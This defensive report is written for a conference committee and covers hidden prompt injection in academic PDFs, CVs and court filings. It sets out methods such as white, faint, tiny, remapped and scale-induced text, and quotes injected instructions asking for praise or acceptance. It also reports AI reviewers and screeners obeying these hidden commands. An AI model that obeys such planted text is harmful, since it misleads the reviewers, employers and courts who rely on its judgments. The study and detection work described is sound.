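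Models that resist a familiar attack may also stop resisting it when the wording changes. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes giving ChatGPT a preprint already known to contain a hidden prompt. ChatGPT recognised the paper, called the hidden text a serious breach of integrity and advised acceptance only if the authors removed it. After a slight change to the prompt's wording, ChatGPT was far more enthusiastic about the paper. This was an informal test of one paper, but it fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models have memorised known attacks.

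Most of the peer-review experiments used fixed wording, but a real author can keep revising an instruction until it works. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, summarise an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that included such revision, using 100 ICLR 2025 submissions and three AI reviewers. A fixed instruction raised scores significantly. When Zhou and colleagues refined the instruction against a stand-in reviewer, ratings came close to the maximum within a few rounds, and the refined text partly worked on other models. An author can do the same with any chatbot that accepts PDFs.

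A general score for resisting prompt injection, whether from a vendor or an outside tester, is therefore of limited use to the conference unless the test included uploaded PDFs. The committee would learn more by testing its own tool. It could take papers that the tool rejects when they're clean, add several hidden requests in new wording, and run them again. Rerunning the clean papers would show how much the verdicts vary without hidden text.

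## Reading page images instead of the text layer

The most direct way to keep hidden text from a model is not to extract it. The conference's tool could render each page as an image and give the model only that. This defeats most of the tricks in Liu and Ming's catalogue, but a model can still read text that people overlook in an image.

### Why hidden text drops out

Take a clean paper, *C*, and a copy, *H*, to which the author has added a line of pure white text on a white background. The renderer paints white letters onto white paper, which changes no pixels. With *I* for the page image:

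*I(H) = I(C)*

A model that receives only the page image gets the same input whether or not the PDF contains the hidden line, so the line can't affect its answer, regardless of the wording or how readily the model follows instructions. The same applies to unpainted, transparent, covered and off-page text, because none of it changes the image.

Font remapping fails too, because rendering doesn't use the /ToUnicode table. Malicious fonts like those Xiong and colleagues built do change the page, but the model then reads the same altered sentence as everyone else. The order in which the file stores its text also stops mattering. The model has to work out the column order from the page and may get it wrong, but the file's author can't control that mistake by rearranging the stored text.

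All of this assumes that the model receives no extracted text alongside the page images. When a developer uploads a PDF through their APIs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all add the extracted text. A developer who wants the model to read only images has to render the pages first and send them as ordinary images.

The tool's renderer also has to draw the same page the committee sees, and PDF engines sometimes draw the same file differently. In 82 of Liu and Ming's 532 groups of test files, the engines extracted the same text but drew visibly different pages. Many of those differences may be trivial, but the safest course is to give the committee the same rendered pages as the model.

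### The same service at 120 pages

The best test of image-only reading used Gemini 3's web chat. When Liu and Ming uploaded one-page files, the chat exposed none of the 25 gaps. They then added harmless pages to the files, keeping the attack on the last page.

| Length of file | Semantic overrides | Hidden text | Reading order | Font decoding | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 page | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
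| 40 pages | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 80 pages | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 120 pages | 3 of 3 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 21 of 25 |

The web chat gave the user no sign that anything had changed.

Liu and Ming infer that the service reads short files as images and switches to text extraction for long ones. This seems very likely, because the false answers at 120 pages existed only in the extracted text. A model reading page images cannot return the contents of an invisible /ActualText entry.

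Liu and Ming's second inference, that Google switches from page images to text to save money, is much weaker, and they offer it only as a likely explanation. According to Google's developer guide, each PDF page counts as 258 tokens, so 120 page images would come to about 31,000. By Anthropic's estimate, the text of 120 ordinary pages would come to 180,000 to 360,000, which would make images the cheaper input. Liu and Ming could still be right, because the guide covers the API rather than the web chat, and token counts exclude the cost of rendering. But a fixed limit on the number of images in a conversation would explain the results equally well.

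The test also doesn't show where the switch happens. It could be anywhere from 81 to 120 pages, and file size rather than page count could trigger it. Because the attack was always on the last page, the service might have read the early pages as images and only the later ones as text.

Google's API had 12 gaps on one-page files, none of them in font decoding, while the web chat had six font-decoding gaps on 120-page files. The web chat therefore seems to fall back on a different extractor from the API's, one that lets more hidden text through.

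This is a concern for the conference because authors choose the length of their files. A 12-page paper would be protected, but an author who knew about the switch to text extraction could attach a long appendix and put the hidden text at the end. A page limit on uploads would prevent that, as would a tool that always sends images and rejects a file it can't handle instead of extracting the text without warning.

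### Faint text

Text that exactly matches its background leaves no trace in the page image, but text that nearly matches does. The almost-white text that Murray's OCR program, Tesseract, could read was #fefefe on a white background (#ffffff), a difference of 1 in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255.

W3C's accessibility guidelines measure how well text stands out by its contrast ratio:

contrast ratio = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

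*L*₁ is the relative luminance, or brightness, of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one. Black has a luminance of 0 and white of 1. For the greys used here, the luminance comes from the colour value *v* as a fraction of 255:

*L* = ((*v* + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

With *v* = 254/255, the luminance of #fefefe is about 0.991, so its contrast with white is 1.05 / 1.041, or about 1.01 to 1. The guidelines' minimum for ordinary text is 4.5 to 1, and identical colours have a contrast of exactly 1 to 1, so a person would almost certainly see blank paper.

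The lightest grey that meets the 4.5:1 contrast standard on white is #767676. There are 136 lighter greys before pure white, and many of them are easy enough to read. An attacker wants the pale ones that software can still detect but people don't notice.

Tesseract's result probably depends on what else is in the picture. OCR programs commonly convert an image to black and white before reading it, using a cut-off based on the shades present. In a small area containing only white and almost-white, the cut-off can fall between the two, so that text only one step darker than the background becomes black. Murray's tool creates these conditions by cropping the page to the suspicious passage. On a full page of black print, the cut-off would more likely fall between black and almost-white, which would erase the faint line.

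*SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for AI agents that work from browser screenshots, inverts near-white regions before reading them because low-contrast text is hard to recover from them directly.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, may not use OCR. The experiments on such models mostly used photographs, generated pictures or screenshots, so they show what a model can pick up from an image but not how often an attack using faint text on a PDF page would succeed.

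In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), one set of attacks drew text into images without changing any pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On a white page, that limit would allow text in #f7f7f7, which has a contrast of about 1.07 to 1. At font size 30, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer 37.6% of the time with eight copies of the text and 26.6% with one. At font size 10, the rate with eight copies was 7.4%, so very faint text seems to need large letters.

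*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) had less success with photographs. When it blended the letters into the background pixel by pixel, the attack worked at most 10% of the time. These two figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks had different goals, but they suggest that fainter text makes an attack considerably less reliable, though not safe to ignore.

Cleaning up the image can help, but simple methods can also make some hidden text stand out more. For example, rounding every colour value to one of 16 evenly spaced levels would turn everything from 247 upwards pure white, including #fefefe and #f7f7f7. But 246 would become 238, so text in a slightly darker grey would become easier to see. Blurring, as Murray does, avoids this sharp cut-off between shades.

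### Small print

Very small text is a weaker threat, because shrinking letters eventually makes them illegible to the model too. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) rendered 1,000 harmful requests as images, in letters from 6 to 28 pixels high, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL. Almost none worked at 6 pixels, and the attack worked best at medium sizes. The study tested whether text in images gets past a model's safety training, and it didn't use PDF pages, but the results give a rough idea of what text sizes these models can read.

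How many pixels a letter gets depends on how large the service makes the page. Google scales large pages down to at most 3,072 pixels a side and small ones up to 768. A US Letter page is 792 points high, so each point of type gets between about 1 and 3.9 pixels:

| Type size | Page 768 pixels high | Page 3,072 pixels high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points (body text) | 10 pixels | 39 pixels |
| 7 points (a small footnote) | 7 pixels | 27 pixels |
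| 2 points | 2 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 1 point | 1 pixel | 4 pixels |

The one-point text that Sahoo and colleagues used would be under 6 pixels high even on the larger page. A model could read two-point text on that page, perhaps, while a committee member who didn't zoom in might mistake it for a thin line.

This gives the conference some control. If its tool rendered pages about 1,300 pixels high, seven-point footnote text would be 11 or 12 pixels high and two-point text only about three. But legitimate small print, such as the labels on a crowded chart, might also become unreadable.

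A lower attack success rate means little if the model can no longer read the paper. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026), a study of documents rendered as images, therefore measures both how well a model answers questions about clean pages and how often it carries out embedded commands. The conference should judge its own settings by both measures.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

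Services often resize images before a model receives them. When software shrinks an image, it calculates each new pixel from a group of original ones, and an attacker can set the original pixels so that words appear only in the smaller version.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested this with 300 generated pictures, each 512 pixels square, of busy textures such as foliage and woven cloth. They asked four commercial models to describe each picture and any text in it, at full size and again after shrinking it. An attack counted as a success only if the model did not report the hidden words at full size but did report them in the smaller version.

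| Size after shrinking | Average success across four models |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels square | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels square | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels square | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels square | 5.60% |

The attack therefore depends on severe shrinking. No service that reads documents would reduce a whole page to 64 pixels, and Google's minimum of 768 is well above the largest size in the table. A picture a twelfth as wide as a 768-pixel page would be about 64 pixels wide, but a person viewing the page at normal size would also see it shrunk and might notice the words. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that people can't see them.

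Getting a model to report the words is also much easier than getting it to act on them. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages for AI agents, Gemini 3 Flash took an action the attacker wanted in 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% for the baseline. For GPT-4o, the figures were 3.67% and 1.67%. These are differences of five and six cases out of 300, which could be mostly chance.

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) reports a higher success rate of 84.5% across several scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for attacks with fixed images. Its attack repeatedly adjusts an image based on the target model's responses, so the attacker must be able to see them. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, finished their images before querying any of the four models.

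Neither study used PDFs. A PDF renderer resizes a picture at least once more to fit it to the page, and the attacker's pattern would have to survive that too.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, compression, smoothing and similar clean-up steps barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 68% without them and 67 to 69% with them. A check that compared the full-size image with nine shrunken versions cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% in a separate set of tests. It wrongly rejected none of 70 clean images, but with a sample that small, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be around 4%.

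### Instructions in plain sight

Readers can miss words inside a figure even when the words aren't faint or tiny. A committee member may glance at a screenshot or a dense diagram without reading every label, and switching from the text layer to page images gives the model those labels for the first time.

Models may be somewhat less likely to follow instructions in images than in text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, harmful requests worked on GPT-4o 36% of the time as text and 8% as images. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 47% and 22%. The rates differed little for Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repeat-After-Me* that developers may train models less to follow instructions in images, so a model can read the words but treat them as data.

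That protection is weak against a determined attacker. Chen and colleagues added one small line of text to the top of an image to make the model reveal private information or issue an exact command to another program, while the user asked for something unrelated. Older attacks, which wrote ordinary malicious instructions on the image, succeeded at most 18% of the time on commercial models. Chen and colleagues instead supplied the opening of the answer they wanted and told the model to begin with it. A second model then reworded the line until it worked or the attempts ran out. For the malicious commands, this succeeded at least 47% of the time on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

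A paper-screening tool with no access to other programs couldn't issue such a command. But it is much easier to make a model write the opening of a favourable review than an exactly formatted command, so these results are not reassuring for the conference. The results come from images, though, and nobody has shown the same success rate with rendered papers.

Models can also be worse at detecting an attack in an image than in text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested how well several models detected injections in web pages from text and from screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 83 on text to 79 on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano's fell from 78 to 38. A detector trained for the task scored 93 on screenshots, so the images did contain enough information to detect injections.

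### Giving the model both versions

A model that receives both the page image and the extracted text could in principle detect a conflict between them, but either input can also carry an attack.

| What the author uses | Text only | Image only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted, covered or off-page text | Often reaches the model | Doesn't reach it | Often reaches it |
| A font remapping | Often reaches the model | Doesn't reach it | Often reaches it |
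| Very faint or very small text | Usually reaches the model | Sometimes reaches it | Usually reaches it |
| Words stored as pixels in a figure | Doesn't reach the model without OCR | Reaches it if legible | Reaches it if legible |

Whether supplying the page image along with the text helps depends on what the model does when the two conflict, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test of Gemini 3 with one-page files. It found 12 exposed gaps through the API, which supplies both versions, and none in web chat, which apparently used only the image. The two products may differ in other ways, but if having the image let the model catch false text, the API should have done much better. The assistants in Howard's algebra quiz noticed a mismatch but still answered the invisible question.

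The two routes can also reinforce each other. Chen and colleagues found cases where a text injection failed by itself but succeeded once they added one in an image. Some attacks also produce no conflict between the page image and the extracted text. If the model can read a line of near-white (#fefefe) text in the image, the same words appear in both, and the match makes them look genuine.

A tool that sends both the page images and the text layer, and leaves the model to reconcile them, therefore loses the main benefit of using images. Unless something other than the model compares the two first, the conference would do better to send only the images and accept that the model will occasionally misread a digit.

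## Hidden instructions found in papers, CVs and court filings

Most of the hidden text found in real documents is simply white, tiny, or both. The reported cases show no sign of font remapping or false /ActualText entries, although Liu and Ming found that both work on many services. This may reflect how people searched more than what authors did, because white text is among the easiest kinds to find.

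### The July 2025 preprints

The best-known cases became public in July 2025. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science.

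The journal Nature independently found 18 such preprints, according to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also counted 18, one more than Nikkei. The three lists probably overlap heavily, so adding their counts would be wrong.

Lin sorted the hidden text in his 18 papers into four types:

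- Ten papers told the model to write a positive review.
- Three told it to recommend acceptance and supplied reasons, such as the paper's novelty.
- Two combined both requests.
- Three dictated an outline of the review, with four strengths to praise and four minor weaknesses to mention.

The outline is the cleverest of these because a review that asks for clearer figures and a few more details looks normal, whereas an editor might wonder about one with no criticism.

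Seven of the 18 papers contained identically worded hidden instructions. Lin takes this as a sign that authors copied from each other. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces the idea to a tweet by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper posted that December. Both were meant to expose the weakness, not to get a paper accepted.

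Lin found the papers by using a search engine to look for phrases such as those requesting a positive review, and limiting the results to arXiv. This method works only if the searcher can guess the wording and the file is public. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers, and a search of Google Scholar found nothing in published, peer-reviewed papers.

Peer-reviewed papers may still have contained hidden text. Lin points out that authors could add it to the version they submit and remove it before publication, so the 18 he found may be only those whose authors forgot to remove it. The evidence from ICML 2025 fits this explanation. Murray notes that the organisers found hidden prompts in accepted papers, but when he ran PhantomLint on the 3,257 papers still listed as accepted, it raised only three alarms, all false. The authors may have removed the text from their final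 versions. PhantomLint could also have missed it, because it looks for wording similar to ten known phrases.

### How authors and universities responded

A KAIST associate professor who co-authored one of the papers told Nikkei that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the paper, due to appear at ICML, would be withdrawn. KAIST said it had not known about the practice and would write guidelines on AI use. A Waseda professor defended the text as a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI", since many conferences forbid reviewers from giving papers to a chatbot.

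Some authors may not have known that their papers contained hidden prompts. According to The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*, Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University, who co-authored two such papers, said that a co-author had inserted the prompts without telling him. This is plausible, because white text is as invisible to a co-author checking the PDF as it is to a reviewer. The Stevens Institute of Technology said it was reviewing a case under its own policies.

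Lin classes hiding instructions in a paper as a "questionable research practice", a category below fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. He chose the label partly because it doesn't require proof of what each author intended. The white text in a file doesn't show whether its author copied a trick from social media or set out to deceive an editor.

### A wider search

Murray looked beyond preprints. He started with the 17 of Lin's papers that were still online, then searched Google for other PDFs and web pages containing familiar phrases. He opened each file to check whether a person could see the text, and found it hidden in 113 documents and visible in six.

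Of the 113, 65 were CVs, 42 were preprints, three were blog posts, two were theses and one was a book chapter. The preprints were 22 PDFs and 20 web pages, some of which may be the same paper in two formats.

Almost all the CVs contained instructions for the model to recommend hiring the candidate. Some used the same wording as the default text of a free tool that Greshake released in 2023 for hiding text in CVs. Other authors seem to have wanted to annoy users of the AI system. One CV included a request for a story about Shrek and Donkey, and a thesis included an instruction to replace every word with "cheater". The instruction in the book chapter was to tell readers that a chatbot had taken the material from a named website.

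The 113 documents don't show how common hidden text is. Murray searched for documents that contained it, so he has no count of ordinary CVs to compare them with. He could also find only documents whose hidden words Google had extracted and indexed, which excluded scans with no text layer and PDFs behind a login.

### Nearly 200,000 CVs

Recruitment companies can search CVs that Google can't. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment platform, in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Of these, 83,277 came from hireEZ's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' application systems and went back to July 2019.

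Their detector first looked for text that a person would struggle to see because the type was smaller than about four points, the colour was close to the background, or the area looked almost blank when rendered. A language model then read each suspicious passage and decided whether it was an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover watermark.

The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained no instructions, only hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advert, which is the old trick of adding keywords in white text. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" and count it as a kind of prompt injection.

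| Set of CVs | Flagged | Share of the set | Share of flagged CVs with instructions | Approximate number with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate matching, 2024–25 | 993 | 1.19% | 9.5% | 94 |
| Application systems, 2019–25 | 1,037 | 0.91% | 4.3% | 45 |

About 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, therefore contained a hidden instruction. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article about the study, doesn't make this distinction and describes the whole 1% as containing "hidden instructions". A hidden list of false skills may harm an employer just as much, but it's a different problem from a model following instructions hidden in a CV.

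The study also doesn't show a sustained rise in the rate of cheating. In the older set, the rate was 0.6 to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer set, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, although the estimated number of manipulated CVs still grew because hireEZ received more CVs overall. The study's abstract nonetheless states that hidden injections have increased noticeably in the past one to two years, and Duke's article describes the trend as accelerating.

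Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that applicants then became more cautious. Neither explanation has been tested. Hardly anyone screened CVs with language models in 2019, so applicants who hid text in their CVs that year were trying to influence keyword searches.

Correcting for the errors that Zhang and colleagues found would lower their 1% estimate, which they call a conservative lower bound. They compared their detector with a second one on 62,029 CVs and checked samples by hand. The main detector flagged 793 CVs, of which they estimate that about 683 were real cases. The second detector found 41 more, bringing the total to about 724 known cases, fewer than the 793 flagged.

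Cases that both detectors missed could raise the share much more. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%, or some 1,800 missed cases. The real share of CVs with hidden text in this group could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 4%.

Font remapping would always get past the main detector's visual checks. Zhang and colleagues also found no sign of the machine-optimised gibberish that researchers use in some laboratory attacks. Applicants may not be using it, but a model asked to separate manipulation from accidents could also easily mistake it for a conversion error.

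### Hidden text in court

Courts have more reason than employers to find out who hid the text and why, and they publish their decisions. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding a command in their client's otherwise ordinary claim for unpaid wages and overtime. The fine was R$84,250, a tenth of the R$842,500.87 at stake. OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar association, published an article calling the ruling the country's first public precedent of its kind.

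The hidden text was white on white. According to *Prompt Injection in a Brazilian Courtroom*, it instructed an AI system to contest the claim only superficially and to leave the documents unchallenged. That instruction makes most sense if the lawyers were targeting the employer's lawyers, who would be the ones contesting the claim, but Marques, in *Prompt injection*, describes the target as the judiciary's own AI systems. Galileu, a generative AI system that Brazil's labour courts use to help draft rulings, flagged the hidden passage while processing the file.

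The client still won part of the case, but the hidden command probably didn't affect the outcome. The employer never defended the claim, so there was no response for an AI tool to weaken.

In another Brazilian case, decided by TRT-5, a regional labour court, an appeal ended with an instruction in white text to grant every request in it. The court imposed a fine for bad faith and ordered ethics and criminal investigations. In June, Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reported that the bar association in Rondônia had provisionally suspended another lawyer suspected of hiding commands in a petition. The association acted on its own initiative, before the court had formally notified it.

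CIJMG, a body that issues technical notes for the courts of Minas Gerais, treats hidden commands as deliberate procedural fraud (CIJMG, 2026). It considers judges' caution with AI tools the most effective barrier and calls for continuous human control. This advice remains reasonable despite Galileu's success in Parauapebas, because a system that flags one hidden passage may follow another.

A person noticed the hidden text in a Connecticut court filing. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion for default on 24 July 2026. A default would have let him win because the other side had failed to respond properly. According to the court order quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, tiny white text in the motion told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to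 work towards reversing the chief clerk's earlier refusal of a default.

According to Zeller in *AI Advisory*, a court employee noticed an odd stretch of white space and looked more closely. The hidden text was in three-point type. EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) quotes findings that the court then warned Elliott specifically about concealing text and that he did it again.

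Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that in August the court barred him from filing documents electronically. This sanction is fairly practical, since hidden white text doesn't show up on paper. According to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, Judge Walter Spader compared the hidden text to an improper ex parte communication, in which one side addresses the court without the other side knowing.

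OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) notes that the court doesn't use AI. The court could still sanction the plaintiff because hidden instructions are like a private message to the judge, which is improper even if the judge throws it away unread.

### Hidden text as a trap for reviewers

The Waseda professor's defence is partly convincing. If a conference bans AI reviews, text that only a machine reads won't affect a reviewer who follows the ban. A reviewer who breaks it has less reason to complain when the machine produces a strange result.

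Lin replies that a real trap wouldn't help the author. Someone who only wanted to expose a chatbot could tell it to review a different paper. All 18 of the hidden prompts he found asked for praise or acceptance instead. These prompts would also be bad traps, since most of the models Keuper tested rated papers generously without them.

An author who had hidden such a prompt partly conceded this in an interview for *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA, a philosophy site. Asked about a neutral alternative, such as telling the model to refuse or to write a risotto recipe, the author said it hadn't come to mind at the time but would have been the safer choice. The author also objected that an obvious trap doesn't work, because a reviewer who sees a risotto recipe will delete it and try again.

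A trap for AI reviewers can be hard to notice without favouring the paper. One preprint that Murray found contained an instruction for any AI reviewer to use the phrase "methodically considered" and change nothing else, which wouldn't raise the paper's score. But an author who sets such a trap has to persuade the organisers that the phrase didn't appear by chance, and has an interest in discrediting a bad review.

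Organisers are better placed to do it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a blog post by the ICML 2026 programme chairs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), describes the trap they set. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B allowed them for understanding the paper and polishing the review. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to accept Policy A.

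The organisers wrote a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF for a model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident. A person also checked every match, because a reviewer might mention the hidden text to report it.

They found both phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. ICML rejected all 497 papers tied to them, roughly 2% of submissions, and deleted the offending reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were affected.

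Agarwal and colleagues later put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. That figure is for coincidental matches, and it seems credible given how the phrases were chosen. Rejecting a paper may still be an unfair penalty, particularly for co-authors who had no part in the review.

They also acknowledge that the trap was easy to avoid. It was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and it mainly caught people who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time.

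NeurIPS 2026 hid text in its papers too, and The Transmitter found reviewers who were unhappy about it. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which made the hidden text visible. He rejected the first paper he was reviewing because he assumed its authors had added the text, but withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers have told reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise authors for it, but a reviewer who doesn't ask could still do so.

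Auer also argues that the trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI. Shah is judging his own project, but the 795 reviews suggest that trust alone wasn't working.

The NeurIPS version may be weaker than ICML's. One reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four papers she was assigned, and the reported phrases include "The claims of the paper", which many people might write without AI help. The organisers refuse to discuss the details and may have other safeguards, but relying on one such phrase alone would risk accusing honest reviewers. ICML avoided that risk by using random pairs of phrases.

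Lin objects to authors who hide requests for praise, but he recommends that journals hide harmless markers to detect banned AI use. He doesn't discuss a drawback of the organisers' trap. Once every paper contains hidden text, a reviewer or scanner that finds some can't immediately tell whether the author has cheated. A conference that sets traps should therefore scan submissions before adding its own text.

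### What conferences and publishers allow

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors to insert text intended to manipulate language models. ICML can reject every submission by an author who does this, whether or not all the authors knew about it. Under this rule, Rudzicz's explanation might not have kept his papers from being rejected. ICML may also give the names of offenders to other conferences and journals that ask.

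ICML's rule is unclear on how it applies to an author who hides a prompt only to detect AI use. ICML accepted such prompts before its 2026 conference, according to the philosophy site's article. The current wording bans "any attempts at prompt injection" and gives seeking a favourable review only as an example. Telling a model to use a particular phrase also manipulates it, so an author would be unwise to rely on the earlier exception.

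Rules on reviewers vary much more:

| Organisation | What reviewers may do with AI |
|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Nothing under Policy A; understand papers and polish reviews under Policy B |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Background research, but not uploading the paper to a chatbot |
| ICLR 2026 | Use it if they disclose this and take responsibility for the output |
| Elsevier and Cell Press, July 2025 | Nothing |
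| Springer Nature and Wiley, July 2025 | Limited use, with disclosure |

The ICLR entry is based on ICLR's own published policy. The publishers' rules come from Lin, who checked them on 7 July 2025, so they may have changed since. He also cites a 2024 survey of 100 leading medical journals, which found that 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed it within limits and 22% gave no guidance.

The defence of hidden text as a trap depends on whether the venue lets reviewers use AI. A hidden request for praise can affect only rule-breakers at a journal that bans AI, but it misleads reviewers who have done nothing wrong if the journal allows it. Some conferences now use AI themselves. For example, the AI conference AAAI-26 gave every paper an AI-written review without a score, alongside the human reviews. An author who hides a command in a paper submitted there is attacking the conference's own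 review process, and can't defend the command as a trap.

### Undetected attacks and changed decisions

No one can reliably estimate how many attacks go unnoticed. Elliott's white text left a gap that an employee could see, but the same words placed between two lines of ordinary text would leave no gap. Conference submissions are mostly private, and an author can submit one PDF and publish another.

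Nobody has shown that a hidden instruction in these cases changed a decision. Zhang and colleagues had no record of who was hired and chose not to test live hiring systems. ICML 2025 accepted papers that contained hidden prompts, but their reviewers may not have used AI, or may have liked the papers anyway. Such prompts raise scores in laboratory tests, so they could have helped some of these papers.

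The best evidence that hidden text affects real reviews comes from the ICML 2026 trap. Reviewers gave the PDFs to chatbots they had chosen themselves and submitted the output. The hidden text changed the wording of at least 795 reviews. An author's hidden request for praise could have reached the same chatbots the same way. But it's much easier to get a model to include two harmless phrases than to change its verdict, and the reviewer can still change the score.

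If each reviewer has a 1% chance of pasting in an AI review, a paper with four reviewers has about a 4% chance of receiving at least one. The true figure is probably higher, since the trap missed careful users and the count excludes everyone under Policy B. Even so, an author who hides instructions would risk having all their submissions rejected for a small chance of influencing one review.

Conferences could find out more, because they hold the original PDFs and the reviews. The post on Gelman's blog calls on ICML and NeurIPS to scan their submissions and report how many contain instructions to AI reviewers. If they also compared the scores in AI-written and human reviews of those papers, they could begin to measure whether the instructions worked.

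## Tests of detectors and what detection requires

A conference can scan its submissions with four kinds of detector. It can run a classifier on the extracted text, inspect the PDF's structure for suspicious constructs, compare the extracted text with the page as displayed, or use a model trained on attacked and harmless files. Researchers have tested all four, but mostly on different files, so the scores can't be used to rank the detectors.

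### Classifiers that read only the text

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a guide for developers, describes Prompt Guard as a small, freely available classifier that labels a string "benign" or "malicious". Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a page from a company that hosts the model, lists a recall of 97.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. By these figures, it catches nearly all attacks and flags one harmless input in a hundred.

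Prompt Guard did far worse on hidden text in PDFs. In CrackedPDFs (July 2026), Thienpreecha and Subramanian gave it only the extracted text, and it caught about 245 of 973 attacked files, a recall of 0.252. Their other scores imply that about 86% of its alarms were correct.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the classifier defines malicious text. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, limits "malicious" to text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped a separate label for injections because it was too broad to be useful. But some hidden messages in CrackedPDFs steer a summary, which an attacker can do without mentioning earlier instructions. Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite both generations of Prompt Guard, so the narrower definition may not explain the whole gap.

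Long documents are another problem, because Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments, and the 12-page paper, at 18,000 to 36,000 tokens, would need 36 to 71 segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, between 30% and 51% of papers with no hidden instructions would trigger at least one. Errors within one paper are probably related, so the real figure would be lower, but the false-alarm rate for single inputs is still a poor guide to the rate for whole papers.

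Detectors also work poorly when they receive the whole text at once. Zhang and colleagues tried general-purpose detectors on CVs they had labelled by hand and had limited success, which they attribute to the ordinary text overwhelming the hidden part. A classifier that receives only text also can't show that the author hid any of it.

### Scanners that inspect the file

Liu and Ming built a scanner that reads the PDF's objects without rendering the page. Its rules look for constructs that can make the visible page differ from the extracted text, such as replacement text, unpainted text, switched-off layers, ambiguous reading order and fonts with missing character tables. The scanner ignores wording, so the language and tone of the hidden text don't affect detection.

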